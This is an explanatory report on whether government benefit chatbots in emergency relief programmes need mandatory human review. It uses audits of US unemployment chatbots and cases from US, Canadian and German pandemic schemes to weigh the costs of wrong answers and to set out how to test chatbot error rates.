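# Mandatory human review of answers from government benefit chatbots in emergency financing programmes

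## What benefit chatbots do and what human review of them means

An emergency financing programme is a temporary scheme of public grants, loans or income support that a government sets up in response to a crisis. These schemes open at short notice, often several at once, and the people who need them have to find out quickly whether they qualify, how to apply and by when. Many governments answer these questions with a benefit-information chatbot, a public body's automated service that answers questions about support programmes but does not decide claims. Whether staff should have to check its answers depends on how the chatbot produces them and how close they come to telling a person what she is entitled to. It also depends on what the check involves, because "human review" can refer to at least five different arrangements.

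During the COVID-19 pandemic, small businesses in the United States had to make sense of several aid schemes. The Paycheck Protection Program lent them money to keep paying their staff, and the government forgave the loan if the business spent it mostly on wages. The Economic Injury Disaster Loan Emergency Advance was a grant, despite its name, so businesses did not have to repay it. Washington Technology's *Tetra Tech turns AI into small business COVID relief tool* also lists Express Bridge Loans and SBA Debt Relief (the SBA is the Small Business Administration, the federal agency for small firms). Partly because the SBA was taking so many calls, Tetra Tech, an engineering company, built its own chatbot to guide businesses through the schemes. It gave a short answer and a link to the right government site, with a disclaimer that nobody should base a decision on the answer. Readers have more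 reason to ignore the same disclaimer on a government chatbot, since the government wrote the rules.

### One question, two chatbots

A café owner might ask a chatbot, "Can I get this loan if I started trading in January?" If the loan were open to any business that was operating on 15 February and had someone on its payroll by then, the right reply would be that January is early enough, but that she also needs to have hired somebody by 15 February. A careful clerk would probably also ask which loan she means and which year she started trading.

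A rule-based chatbot matches the café owner's question to an answer that staff wrote in advance. The simplest version is a decision tree, a series of if-then steps that the user follows by pressing buttons. Others compare the typed words with expected phrases and print the stored answer that matches best. If her question is matched to "Who can apply?", she gets the whole eligibility rule, including the payroll condition. If it is matched to "How do I apply?", she gets a correct link to the form but nothing about dates. If the chatbot finds no match, she gets an apology.

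*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports how the unemployment insurance chatbots of 25 US states answered three questions. Unemployment insurance is an ordinary benefit, but it delivered much of the pandemic's income support. When asked which documents a claimant needs, the Massachusetts chatbot pointed to a form for people who had been overpaid, and New York's asked the user to rephrase. New Jersey's replied with a notice that the federal pandemic benefits had ended on 4 September. The notice was accurate, but it had been written for a different question and was still in the system long after the emergency. A newly unemployed person could easily take it to mean that there was no money to claim. A rule-based chatbot can therefore misinform users even when every stored sentence is correct, because it may give an answer written for a different question or an earlier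 time.

A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose each answer afresh instead of finding a stored one. Usually, the software turns the café owner's question into a search, the search picks out passages from official pages, the software passes the question and passages to the model, and the model writes a reply. This process handles unforeseen questions much better, but it can go wrong at more points. The search may fetch last month's version of the rules, or the page on the Emergency Advance, which is a grant despite having "Loan" in its name. Even when given the right passage, the model may omit a condition and reply, "Yes. Since you started trading in January, before the 15 February cut-off, you are eligible." That answer is wrong if she hired her first employee in March.

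Chatbots are known to make mistakes with dates. Unemployment insurance counts earnings over a "base period", normally the first four of the last five completed quarters before the claim. When Ho and colleagues tested Michigan's chatbot, it gave that rule and listed the five quarters correctly, but then picked the last four instead of the first four. When asked about a spell of unemployment that ended in January 2019, South Dakota's chatbot gave an impossible base period that ran to June 2019. It also cited an earnings threshold of $1,700 that the researchers could not find in any of the state's public documents.

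The generative chatbots were still more helpful overall in that audit, but their mistakes are harder for users to spot. When a rule-based chatbot gets a question wrong, its reply is usually off topic, and the café owner can see that. A wrong reply from a generative chatbot uses her own words, addresses her dates and reads like a correct one.

### Information, advice and determination

When a business owner asks whether she qualifies for a loan, an agency can respond in three ways, which the law treats differently. It can give general information, such as "The loan is open to businesses that were operating on 15 February and had someone on the payroll." It can give advice on her own circumstances, such as "You started in January, so you qualify." Or it can send a letter approving or refusing her application, which is a determination, an official decision on a claim that normally comes with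 notice and a right of appeal.

The difference between reciting a rule and applying it to somebody matters in US unemployment insurance because federal rules reserve some work for merit staff, meaning civil servants hired under competitive rules. According to Ho and colleagues, this work does not include giving generic answers to common questions, so most state chatbots raise no problem. The Department of Labor does reserve advice to claimants about eligibility in their specific circumstances. Indiana's generative chatbot, told that a claimant had earned $7,000 in the base period, including $3,000 in one quarter, misdescribed the requirements and then concluded that "you meet the first two requirements". Ho and colleagues think that Indiana "seems to have crossed a line", and that seems right. A business loan scheme may have no merit-staff rule, but the same difference exists there.

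Governments mostly rely on disclaimers to limit their chatbots to giving information. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that the UK's GOV.UK Chat is not designed to give personalised advice. Singapore's Chat.Gov.SG uses AI to summarise official pages, and SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* states that it does not assess eligibility or make decisions. Yet the same page offers to point people to relevant support "based on your circumstances", and it is not obvious how software could do that without some judgement about who qualifies. A disclaimer records what the operator intended, but the café owner, who wrote "I" and was answered with "you", will read the reply as being about her. The content of an answer therefore seems a better guide than the service's label to whether the answer needs a check.

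The third category matters because a wrong "no" in a chat window can stop someone from applying. An applicant who is wrongly refused can appeal, but someone who never applies has no determination to appeal against, and the agency may never learn about her.

### Five kinds of review

Most of the confusion about human review comes from using one phrase for checks that happen at different moments.

| Form of review | What the person does | Does the check come before the user has the answer? |
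|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved answer | Reads and approves an answer before the chatbot may give it to anyone | Yes |
| Pre-send review | Reads each composed answer, then releases, corrects or blocks it | Yes |
| Human intermediary | Consults the chatbot and gives the user the answer | Yes, provided the worker really checks it |
| Sampled review | Reads a selection of answers that users have already received | No |
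| Handover | Takes over the conversation from the chatbot | Only for questions the chatbot has not yet answered |

Pre-approved answers suit a rule-based chatbot, which has a finite stock of text for somebody to read. A language model can also use them, by working out what the user is asking and selecting from the approved stock without writing anything itself. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees food assistance, makes a similar distinction. As Ho and colleagues describe its framework, chatbots that use language processing to understand questions and then give preset, human-coded outputs fall into a category that excludes generative responses. New Jersey ran into the weakness of this approach, which is that approval covers only the wording on the day somebody approved it, not whether the answer fits a particular question or what happens when the scheme closes.

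With pre-send review, the chatbot's answer "Since you started trading in January, you are eligible" goes into a queue. A reviewer who knows the scheme adds the payroll condition, and the café owner gets the corrected version somewhat later. For a generative chatbot that the public uses directly, this is the only form of review in which a person checks the actual answer to a user's question before it is sent. But the café owner has to wait longer and the agency needs more staff, and both problems get worse in an emergency, when many people use the site at once.

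A human intermediary uses the chatbot on the applicant's behalf. The café owner phones, and a trained worker types in her question, reads the reply and tells her the answer. Some states did something similar during the pandemic, giving staff internal assistants that helped them learn quickly and answer basic questions. New Jersey now has a generative AI assistant for state employees, who must take a course on AI before they use it. Whether any of this amounts to a check depends on the worker. Ho and colleagues note that unemployment call centres typically put their newest and least experienced staff on the phones to train them. A new recruit who only reads the chatbot's reply aloud to the caller has not usefully reviewed it.

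In sampled review, officials find the error after the chatbot has given its answer. For example, two officials might read 200 of the week's conversations on Friday and notice that the chatbot keeps omitting the payroll condition. They can fix the chatbot for the following week, but they can correct the mistake for the café owner only if the agency kept a record of what she asked and can contact her.

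Handover to a human agent is the form of review that people meet most often, and the easiest to overrate as a way of catching wrong answers. Many of the 25 state chatbots offered an agent on request, and some did so as soon as the user expressed dissatisfaction. Texas's connected the user to an agent whenever it could not answer, and did so at the first question. This works well when the failure is obvious. But the café owner has received a clear and friendly "yes", so she has no reason to be dissatisfied and will not ask for an agent. A "talk to an agent" button would help her only if she suspected the mistake herself. An agency could protect her by designing the chatbot to hand over every question about a person's own eligibility before attempting a reply.

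### How common these chatbots are

Nearly three-quarters of US states had launched a chatbot by mid-2020 to answer common questions about COVID-19 and unemployment insurance, according to counts cited by Ho and colleagues. States turned to chatbots because their telephone lines could not keep up with demand. Claims at state unemployment agencies rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff but managed to add 42 per cent. Claimants in Florida and Wyoming reported waits of eight hours or more. Many of the chatbots were decision trees.

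That figure is not comparable with the 25 states in the later audit, so the two don't show that chatbots have declined. The 2020 count included pandemic chatbots of any sort, while the researchers behind the audit counted those they could find by searching state homepages and unemployment sites. Agencies do add and drop chatbots, though. Nevada's labour department, for example, had one in August 2024 and none by July 2025. Of the 25 states' chatbots, five appeared to be generative. In the researchers' first, simpler attempt in 2024, only Indiana's was.

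National governments have since gone straight to generative chatbots. In May 2026, the UK launched GOV.UK Chat in its GOV.UK app. The chatbot draws on more than 80,000 pages of official guidance. Horton reports that more than 7,800 people had already asked it over 15,000 questions since a soft launch in March, and that benefits were among the most common subjects. Within days of the launch, a tax expert was disputing some of its answers. Government research suggested that the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries.

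The United States followed on 29 September 2026 with America.gov. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, and brings together information from roughly 29,000 government websites, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Joe Gebbia, the US Chief Design Officer, says changes to those websites reach the chatbot immediately. This is an advantage in an emergency, because correcting a page also corrects the chatbot's answers, but it also allows an answer to change before anyone has read the new version.

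America.gov answers questions about benefits and eligibility but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Biometric Update's *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* reports that the site should start taking benefit applications in early 2027. The executive order behind the portal covers public-facing online services that reach more than 100,000 users in any 12 months, with exceptions for tax filing and national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). A national relief scheme with an online application would almost certainly pass that threshold, so in the next crisis America.gov may well both tell business owners whether they qualify and take their applications.

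It is unclear from press coverage whether anyone checks the America.gov chatbot's answers. According to its own description, the site "uses AI to get simple answers only from official government sources", as quoted in Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. That describes only the chatbot's sources, and Michigan's chatbot picked the wrong quarters even though it had the right rule. Biometric Update's detailed account of the site's privacy arrangements mentions no person who reads answers before or after they go out. This is weak evidence that no one does, since a check may exist that no reporter asked about. However, America.gov keeps no chat history, which counts against sampled review in its usual form because staff would have no file of real conversations to draw from. They could still put test questions to the chatbot themselves.

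There is one hint that someone may be monitoring the chatbot's answers. On its first day, it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official federal assessments, but a day later it declined to discuss past elections at all. According to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, it is unclear whether officials had changed the settings. If they had, they did so after people had read the chatbot's answers, and on a subject already in the news. An answer about a loan's start date is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

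## What a wrong answer costs in an emergency programme

A wrong answer from a benefit-information chatbot does little harm to a user who ignores it or checks it elsewhere. A wrong or incomplete answer is a serious error if it could make the user lose money, miss a deadline or lose a right. The chatbot may tell the café owner "no" when she qualifies for the loan, or "yes" when she does not, and the consequences are quite different.

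### A wrong "no" and a wrong "yes"

If the chatbot wrongly tells a café owner that she does not qualify, she does not apply. The agency never opens a file on her, so she has no decision to appeal. She may learn a month later, from another café owner, that she did qualify. If the scheme is still open and has money, she has lost a month. Otherwise she has lost the whole sum. The agency cannot tell from its application records whether she was wrongly turned away or never needed the money.

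Florida's unemployment chatbot made this kind of mistake when Ho and colleagues tested it. The state requires claimants to have earned at least 1.5 times the wages of their best quarter. The imaginary claimant had earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in her best quarter, so she needed $4,500 and met the requirement. The chatbot gave the formula correctly but concluded that $7,000 was not enough. An answer can also deter people without being false. When the researchers asked about quitting a job for health reasons, Colorado's chatbot warned that quitting without good cause just to get benefits is fraud and could lead to criminal penalties. Some sick workers would probably give up on claiming after reading that.

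After a wrong "yes", the café owner applies in good faith and ticks a box to confirm that she meets the conditions. Emergency programmes often pay first and check later, so she soon receives the money and spends it on rent and wages. Months later, an official compares her claim with her payroll records, sees that she hired nobody until March, and asks for the money back. She can usually appeal this determination, but an appeal mainly tests whether the agency applied the rule correctly, which it did. Her complaint is about the answer she got in the spring. She may also be worse off than if she had heard "no" at the start, when she would have cut her costs or looked for other help.

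The best-documented cases of both harms in emergency programmes involve websites, call-centre staff and official documents, not chatbots. They are evidence of the harm a wrong official answer does, but how often chatbots give wrong answers has to be measured separately.

### Loans and advances in the United States

In spring 2020, officials were explaining programmes that had only just been created. In *SBA as a Vehicle for Crisis Relief*, Levin, Cilluffo and Lindsay (2023) report that the SBA issued regulations for some pandemic programmes less than a week after Congress authorised them. On 10 April 2020 alone, the agency received over 4.5 million applications for COVID disaster loans, compared with an average of about 65,000 a year for disaster loans of all kinds before the pandemic.

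A week after Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, small businesses were already complaining of bad information, according to Texas Public Radio's *Government Rush To Help Businesses Has Bumps*. Official wording was easy to misread. A Treasury document put the size of a loan at two months' average payroll plus 25 per cent, which equals 250 per cent of the monthly average, but the station thought the first figure was wrong and the second right. A café with a monthly payroll of $20,000 could borrow $50,000 under this formula. An owner who read the Treasury's phrase as one month's average plus a quarter would have expected only $25,000, and might have thought the loan not worth the paperwork. The interest rate had also moved from around 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent and then to 1 per cent, so an answer could go out of date within days.

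The disaster loans had similar problems for much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined them in *Economic Injury Disaster Loan Program* (2021). The law allowed a non-repayable advance of up to $10,000. On 7 April 2020, the SBA limited it to $1,000 per employee, and six days later it told existing applicants by email. In early July, its website still did not mention the limit. An owner with two employees who relied on the website could have planned on $10,000 and received $2,000. The SBA also cut the maximum loan from $500,000 to $150,000 in May 2020, but did not announce this broadly until February 2021. A chatbot that drew only on the SBA's website could not have given the right figure.

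The application form asked for the "cost of goods sold", a term the SBA did not define for applicants until February 2021. The agency used this figure to estimate the business's loss as six months of gross profit. In GAO's example, a business that takes in $120,000 a year and reports a cost of goods sold of $60,000 has an estimated loss of $30,000. If the owner had wrongly added $30,000 of delivery and sales-staff costs, the estimate would have fallen to $15,000, and so would the loan on offer. Most of the business organisations GAO interviewed said that some applicants did not understand such terms. As a result, some gave incorrect information and others did not apply. GAO interviewed 13 organisations and 22 applicants, which is enough to establish that this happened but not how often.

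The SBA also stopped taking applications on 15 April 2020, reopened on 4 May for agricultural businesses only, and let everyone else back in on 15 June. By 11 July it had no money left for advances. If the café owner had heard a wrong "no" on 10 April and discovered the mistake a week later, she would have had to wait two months to apply and would then have had less than four weeks to claim an advance. Congress paid for more advances at the end of the year, but aimed them at businesses with heavy losses in low-income areas. In an ordinary benefit, which stays open all year, the same mistake would have delayed her by a week.

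### Gross and net income in Canada

The Canada Emergency Response Benefit (CERB) paid $500 a week to people who had stopped working because of the pandemic. Applicants needed an income of at least $5,000 in 2019 or in the 12 months before they applied. For self-employed people, the government meant net income, or income after business expenses. A photographer who billed $9,000 and spent $5,000 on travel and equipment had a net income of $4,000, so she did not qualify.

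In the first weeks, she could easily have got the impression that she did. In the explanatory note to Canada Gazette's *Canada Emergency Response Benefit and Employment Insurance Emergency Response Benefit Remission Order* (2021), the government admits that the information on its website and from call-centre agents was "unclear and incorrect", and that some people applied on the basis of their gross income. The Canada Revenue Agency, which ran the benefit, told a broadcaster that it had always defined self-employment income as net, according to Wealth Professional's *Fallout of CERB’s rushed rollout reaches self-employed Canadians*. The rule may never have changed, but the photographer could act only on what the agency told her about it. In December 2020, the agency said it regretted a "lack of consistent clarity", in a statement quoted by Knowledge Bureau (2021).

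Human review would not necessarily have prevented this. The call-centre agents were repeating the same mistake, and a reviewer who checked a chatbot's answer against the government's website would have approved it. Reviewers can catch answers that depart from the official guidance, but to catch a mistake in the guidance itself, they would need to know what the legislation required and have someone to report the problem to.

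On 26 November 2020, the agency began writing to about 441,000 recipients whose income it could not confirm. Many replied that they had confused gross income with net, though not all of the recipients had. Applications for the benefit closed six days after the first letters went out. In February 2021, the government announced that self-employed people who would have qualified on gross income could keep the money, and in April it formally cancelled their debts through a remission order. The Canada Gazette note estimates that this would help about 30,000 people who had received an average of $8,000 each, at a cost of $240 million. About 6,500 of them had already paid money back, although the agency had not yet required anyone to repay.

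The order shifted the loss from these claimants to taxpayers, but it did nothing for people who had held back from applying. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Government of Canada to reimburse self-employed workers who repaid the CERB* (2021) makes clear that recipients who had repaid could get their money back, but nobody could apply for the benefit retroactively. If two photographers had identical accounts, the one who misunderstood the rule kept perhaps $8,000, while the one who understood it got nothing. Mawani's *CERB Repayments and Taxpayer Recourse* argues that forgiving the debts is unfair to people who read the rules correctly and followed them. That is true, but it would also have been unfair to collect the money from people who had followed official information. By 2021 the government had no option left that treated both photographers well.

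The order was also limited to confusion between gross and net income. A Federal Court ruling on decisions the agency made in April 2025 confirmed this limit, according to Canadian Lawyer. Claimants with other disputes have to fight them separately, and some were still doing so five years after the benefit began.

Students had a different problem because a deadline could make their mistake permanent. The government announced CERB on 25 March 2020 and a separate benefit for students almost a month later. Some students claimed CERB when they should have claimed the student benefit, perhaps because they heard about CERB first. Up to 98,000 people may have done this, according to Canada Gazette's *Certain Emergency Response Benefits Remission Order* (2022). By the time the agency found them ineligible for CERB, the deadline for the student benefit, 30 September 2020, had passed. They could owe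 as much as $14,000 and had no legal way to claim the student benefit.

The government eventually let these students count the student benefit they could have received against their CERB debt. For each four weeks, CERB had paid $2,000 and the student benefit would normally have paid $1,250, so most would owe $750 instead of $2,000. This relief came 20 months after the deadline, and students had to apply for it with supporting documents. The order does not attribute their choice to wrong official advice, but their case suggests that a correct but incomplete answer can still be a serious error. A chatbot that told a student only that she did not qualify for CERB would have been right, but she also needed to know that another benefit existed and closed in September.

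### German grants and guidance that changed at 13:30

The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave small firms and self-employed people a one-off pandemic grant of €9,000, €15,000 or €25,000, depending on how many people they employed. To pay quickly, officials approved applications without a detailed check. Recipients later had to report how much they had needed and return the rest.

Self-employed people cared a great deal about whether they could spend the grant on their own living costs, but the answer on the state's FAQ page changed twice in a month. The economics ministry told the state parliament that the state's appeal court had later tied each recipient's rights to the version in force when she applied (Ministerium für Wirtschaft, Industrie, Klimaschutz und Energie des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Bericht zum neuen Rückmeldeverfahren der NRW-Soforthilfe 2020*, 2023).

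| When the person applied in 2020 | What she could keep for living costs |
|---|---|
| Before 13:30 on 1 April | A flat €2,000, or an amount that she could justify in detail |
| From 13:31 on 1 April to 30 April | A flat €2,000 |
| From 1 May | Nothing |

The ministry explains that the federal government, which paid for much of the scheme, set different rules from those the state had expected. The early guidance was therefore partly a guess about the federal rules. A chatbot answer approved on the morning of 1 April would have been out of date by mid-afternoon, even if neither the chatbot nor the reviewer had made a mistake.

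Verwaltungsgericht Düsseldorf's *20 K 393/22* (2022), an administrative court judgment, shows how a rule change could affect one recipient. A man who ran a fast-food restaurant applied on 30 March 2020 and was approved for €9,000 the same day. The approval letter required him to repay any money that was both more than his lost turnover minus the costs he had saved and not needed to keep his business going or cover a cash shortage. On 31 May, the state issued guidelines that measured need only by the cash shortage over three months, and backdated them to March. By that measure, the restaurant's recovery in May cancelled out its shortages in March and April. The state let him keep €2,000 for living costs and asked for €7,000 back.

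The court annulled the demand. It held that an authority cannot freely reinterpret the terms of a grant after awarding it, and that later rules or information do not count if they differ from what applied at the time. In March 2023 the appeal court took a narrower view, holding that the grant was for cash shortages and not for lost turnover as such, but it agreed that the state's repayment notices were unlawful. According to a summary published by the state parliament, Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, the award letters had not explained clearly enough what a cash shortage was or that the awards were provisional.

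Only some recipients benefited. About 430,000 businesses had received grants, and 1,600 had sued. Three days before the appeal judgment, the state cabinet decided to leave about 283,000 final notices in force because nobody could challenge them any longer. According to another paper from Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, recipients who did not sue have no right to have their notices changed. The state would reconsider only about 84,000 cases it had not yet closed.

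The new calculation can be much more generous. Suppose two restaurants each received €9,000, were €3,000 short in both March and April, and had a surplus of €6,000 in May. Under the old method they had no overall shortage, so each could keep only the €2,000 for living costs and had to repay €7,000. Under the new method, a surplus in May no longer cancels an earlier shortage. A restaurant whose case was still open could therefore keep €8,000 and repay €1,000, while one with a final notice still owed €7,000. It is not known how many of the 283,000 recipients would have gained, since some had no repayment to make.

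Courts in Bavaria have been less sympathetic to arguments based on guidance. The ruling published as Gesetze Bayern's *Corona-Soforthilfe* (2024) concerned whether grants covered staff costs. The court held that if officials were already excluding these costs when they made the award, it did not matter when the FAQ page was updated to say so. VG Ansbach's *AN 15 K 23.1634* (2024) likewise treats only the authority's own understanding and actual practice at the time as decisive. The Düsseldorf court also looked at what the authority was doing when it made the award, so the courts may disagree less than the outcomes suggest. But if official practice is the test, a chatbot answer that misdescribed it would probably do little to help the person who relied on it.

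### Why people might trust a chatbot more than a web page

The Canadian case is good evidence that people act on official information, but it does not show whether they are more likely to act on the same information when it comes from a chatbot. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that they are. As Ho and colleagues summarise their work, automated guidance presents complex law as though it were simple, which Blank and Osofsky call "simplexity". It also replies instantly, addresses the user's own situation and leaves out qualifications, all of which encourage users to rely on the answer.

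A long guidance page might define income, explain which expenses to deduct and list exceptions. Even if the photographer does not understand all of it, she can see that the matter is complicated and that she might need help. If a chatbot replies, "Yes, you earned more than $5,000, so you qualify," she sees none of this. The reply omits the word "net," which would cost her thousands of dollars, and she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

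Governments were oversimplifying long before they had chatbots. CERB was legally two benefits with different income tests, but Canada presented them to the public as one for simplicity. Simplification also has advantages, because people who can't understand the rules may not apply at all, but it becomes a problem when it leaves out a condition that changes the answer.

The argument is weakest on cause and effect, because Blank and Osofsky's causal claim is, as Ho and colleagues note, largely theoretical rather than empirical. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by the UK's Behavioural Insights Team in which chatbots slightly slowed people's search for information but made it feel easier and increased their trust in AI. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that people would give up a grant because of a chatbot. A proper test would give people the same wrong statement about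 an invented scheme, some from a chatbot and others on a web page, and compare how many in each group applied.

The errors in unemployment chatbots also differed in kind from those that worried Blank and Osofsky, who had studied the US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant. Indiana's chatbot handled subtle eligibility questions well but got plain facts and calculations wrong. Ho and colleagues suggest that users might believe these errors more readily because the chatbot's other answers were so relevant. This seems plausible but is untested. The case for checking answers does not depend on this suggestion, because an agency needs to worry as soon as some users act on what the chatbot tells them.

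### Who bears the loss

A person who relies on a private party's false statement can sometimes hold the speaker to it under a rule called estoppel, but this generally does not work against the US government. Ho and colleagues cite two Supreme Court decisions, *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) and *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), for the principle that someone who loses out because of an official's bad advice has no estoppel claim against the agency. They compare the chatbot user who wrongly concludes that she is ineligible with the claimant in *Hansen*. On this reasoning, the café owner who was wrongly told "no" bears the whole loss unless the agency or Congress chooses to help her.

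The Supreme Court has given two main reasons. One is to protect public money from officials' mistakes. The other is the separation of powers, since Congress decides how to spend public money and a court that ordered a payment because an official had misspoken would be making that decision instead. Ho and colleagues find both reasons somewhat weak, because Congress already lets people sue the government for many other wrongs, at a large and unpredictable cost.

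Courts have made rare exceptions. In 1982, a federal appeals court allowed an estoppel claim against the Postal Service after an employee promised a customer $50,000 of insurance on a package and the service was willing to pay only $500. In *Fredericks v. Commissioner* (1997), another appeals court stopped the tax authority from making an assessment because it had repeatedly misled a taxpayer over a decade. The court considered the cost to public funds, whether the officials had authority to act as they did, whether the error was one of law or fact, whether the government gained from the error, and whether the taxpayer had relied on it in a way that could not be undone.

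A claim based on a chatbot's wrong "no" would be fairly strong on some of these points. One grant costs the Treasury very little, the agency chose to put the chatbot on its website, and the café owner cannot undo a missed deadline. Ho and colleagues suggest that some benefit chatbots might meet more of the conditions than the usual case does. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, so the total cost might be large. Courts have also almost never followed *Fredericks*. When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had brought such a case over a US government chatbot's answer, and they expected courts to reject one.

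An airline passenger in Canada did much better in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduced fare for bereaved travellers afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to ask before travelling. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, Air Canada denied responsibility, and the tribunal took its argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have trusted one part of the website more than another, and it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without taking reasonable care.

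The chatbot was wrong about when to apply, the kind of mistake that costs people money in an emergency programme. But neither a public agency nor a claimant could count on the same result. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a private company and does not bind American courts. According to the Mondaq analysis, a private company's disclaimer is only one of the facts that decide whether a customer's reliance was reasonable. A US agency needs a disclaimer less, because the law on estoppel already protects it.

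The need for mandatory human review depends partly on whether an agency already has reason to check its chatbot's answers. Air Canada has a financial reason to check what its chatbot tells customers. A US agency whose chatbot wrongly turns people away, by contrast, pays no damages, and in a scheme with no spending limit it saves the grants they would have received. Embarrassment and political pressure may still make it careful, and Canada cancelled debts that arose from a misunderstanding its own officials had helped to cause. But that relief went to people who had claimed and could complain. People who never apply rarely know they have anything to complain about, so an agency that waits for complaints will hear mostly about its wrong "yes" answers.

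### An illustration of the size of the loss

Imagine that 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a grant of 5,000. The chatbot wrongly tells 2 per cent of them that they are ineligible, which is 2,000 people. Half of those give up, and the other half apply anyway or find out in time. The loss is then:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 5 million

All four numbers are invented. Of these, agencies are least likely to know the share of people who give up. The loss would be 1 million if one in ten gave up and 9 million if nine in ten did. An agency could roughly estimate this share by contacting people who asked about the scheme but did not apply, provided it had kept their details and had their permission to use them.

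The 1,000 people who gave up lose the 5 million under either type of scheme. If the scheme pays everyone who qualifies, the government keeps the money. If it has a fixed budget, as the US advances did, the money goes to other applicants, some of whom may need it less, so society as a whole loses less than 5 million.

The cost of a wrong "yes" has to be calculated separately from that of a wrong "no". Canada's estimate for CERB takes a similar form, 30,000 people multiplied by $8,000, but it measures money the government had already paid out. If the government had collected all of it, taxpayers would have lost only the cost of collection, while claimants would have had to repay an average of $8,000 that most had probably spent. A single total for both kinds of error would hide this difference.

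The calculation also gives a rough limit on how much review is worth. The loss averages 50 per user across all 100,000 users. If reviewers caught every wrong "no", the agency could spend up to 50 per user on review before it cost more than it saved, leaving aside any losses from delay. If they caught half, the limit would fall to 25. An agency could spend far more per answer if it checked only the answers that told people they were ineligible, since these include every wrong "no".

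## Measuring how often the chatbot is wrong

The illustration above assumed that a chatbot wrongly turns away 2 per cent of the people who ask. An agency can measure the actual rate by testing its chatbot before deciding whether to require human review. Governments, auditors and researchers have tested chatbots on unemployment insurance, food assistance, tax and general guidance, but none of the tests described here covered an emergency programme while it was open. They are therefore more useful for learning how to test and which mistakes to look for than for predicting the error rate in the next crisis.

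### Building the test

The test questions should be ones that people have asked, in their own words. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, according to the transparency record that DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, published in October 2025, so its testers have a steady supply. A new relief scheme has no stored questions on its first day, but staff could start with questions from the last crisis and add new ones as calls come in. People often leave out details that affect the answer. A café owner who asks about "this loan" may not say which loan she means or whether she employs anyone. An official who makes up test questions will tend to include both facts, which will make the chatbot look more accurate than it is.

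Next, people who know the scheme should agree on the right answer to each question before they see the chatbot's reply. The GOV.UK team keeps sets of questions, each paired with an "ideal answer", and its testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs them through the chatbot and compares the output with what the team expected. The experts should work from the legislation, not the website. If Canadian officials had copied their ideal answers from their own unclear web pages in April 2020, a chatbot that left out the word "net" might well have passed.

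Marking every reply as either right or wrong loses too much detail. At least four marks are useful, and testers should record separately whether a failure is a serious error.

| Mark | Possible reply to the café owner | Could it cost her money? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "January is early enough, but you also need to have had someone on the payroll by 15 February." | No |
| Incomplete | "January is early enough." | Yes, if she hired nobody until March |
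| Wrong | "No, you had to be trading before January." | Yes, if she gives up |
| Refused | "I can't answer questions about eligibility." | Only if she has nowhere else to ask |

Refusals need their own mark because an agency can make almost any chatbot look accurate by having it refuse everything difficult.

DSIT lists two automated measures that separate false information from missing information. Factual precision normally means the share of facts in a reply that are correct. Factual recall is the share of facts in the ideal answer that the reply includes. Suppose the ideal answer has three facts: January is early enough, the café owner needed an employee by 15 February, and applications close on 30 June. A reply that gives only the first and last has perfect precision, because both are true, but its recall is two-thirds, and it omits the one fact that could lose her the loan. Neither measure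 reflects which fact is missing, so a person still has to read the failures and count the serious ones.

A generative chatbot may also answer the same question differently on another day. The six criteria in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) include consistency and separate scores for accuracy and completeness. The service, which runs the UK government's website, wanted each new version of the chatbot to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. An agency can only check this by rerunning the whole test after every change to the chatbot. In an emergency programme, it would also have to correct the ideal answers and rerun the test whenever the rules change.

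The estimated error rate is also less precise when fewer questions are tested. If experts find 4 serious errors in 200 randomly chosen replies, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. In the earlier illustration, that range would put the loss between about 1 million and 13 million. Even if experts find no serious errors in 300 replies, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, or 1,000 people in every 100,000.

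The measured error rate can depend as much on the mix of questions as on the quality of the chatbot. If serious errors occur in 1 per cent of replies about how to apply and 8 per cent of replies about eligibility, and four out of five users ask how to apply, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 per cent. A test with equal numbers of both questions would give 4.5 per cent for the same chatbot. Testers should therefore report the error rate for each type of question separately and weight the total by the mix of questions users actually ask.

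### The audit of US unemployment chatbots

The Stanford audit by Ho and colleagues is the most useful published test for an agency in this position, because it covers many chatbots that answer questions about one type of benefit. In July 2025, the researchers put three questions of increasing difficulty to the chatbots of 25 states, having decided beforehand what a good answer would contain. The table's split between generative and other chatbots is a count from their state-by-state results.

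| Question | What a good answer needed | Helpful replies, all 25 | Generative (5) | Others (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | A brief description and a link to the application | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| What documents do I need? | A brief description and a link to an explanation | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Am I eligible if I quit my job due to health issues? | An explanation that this depends on the case, and a link to the eligibility rules | 6 | 5 | 1 |

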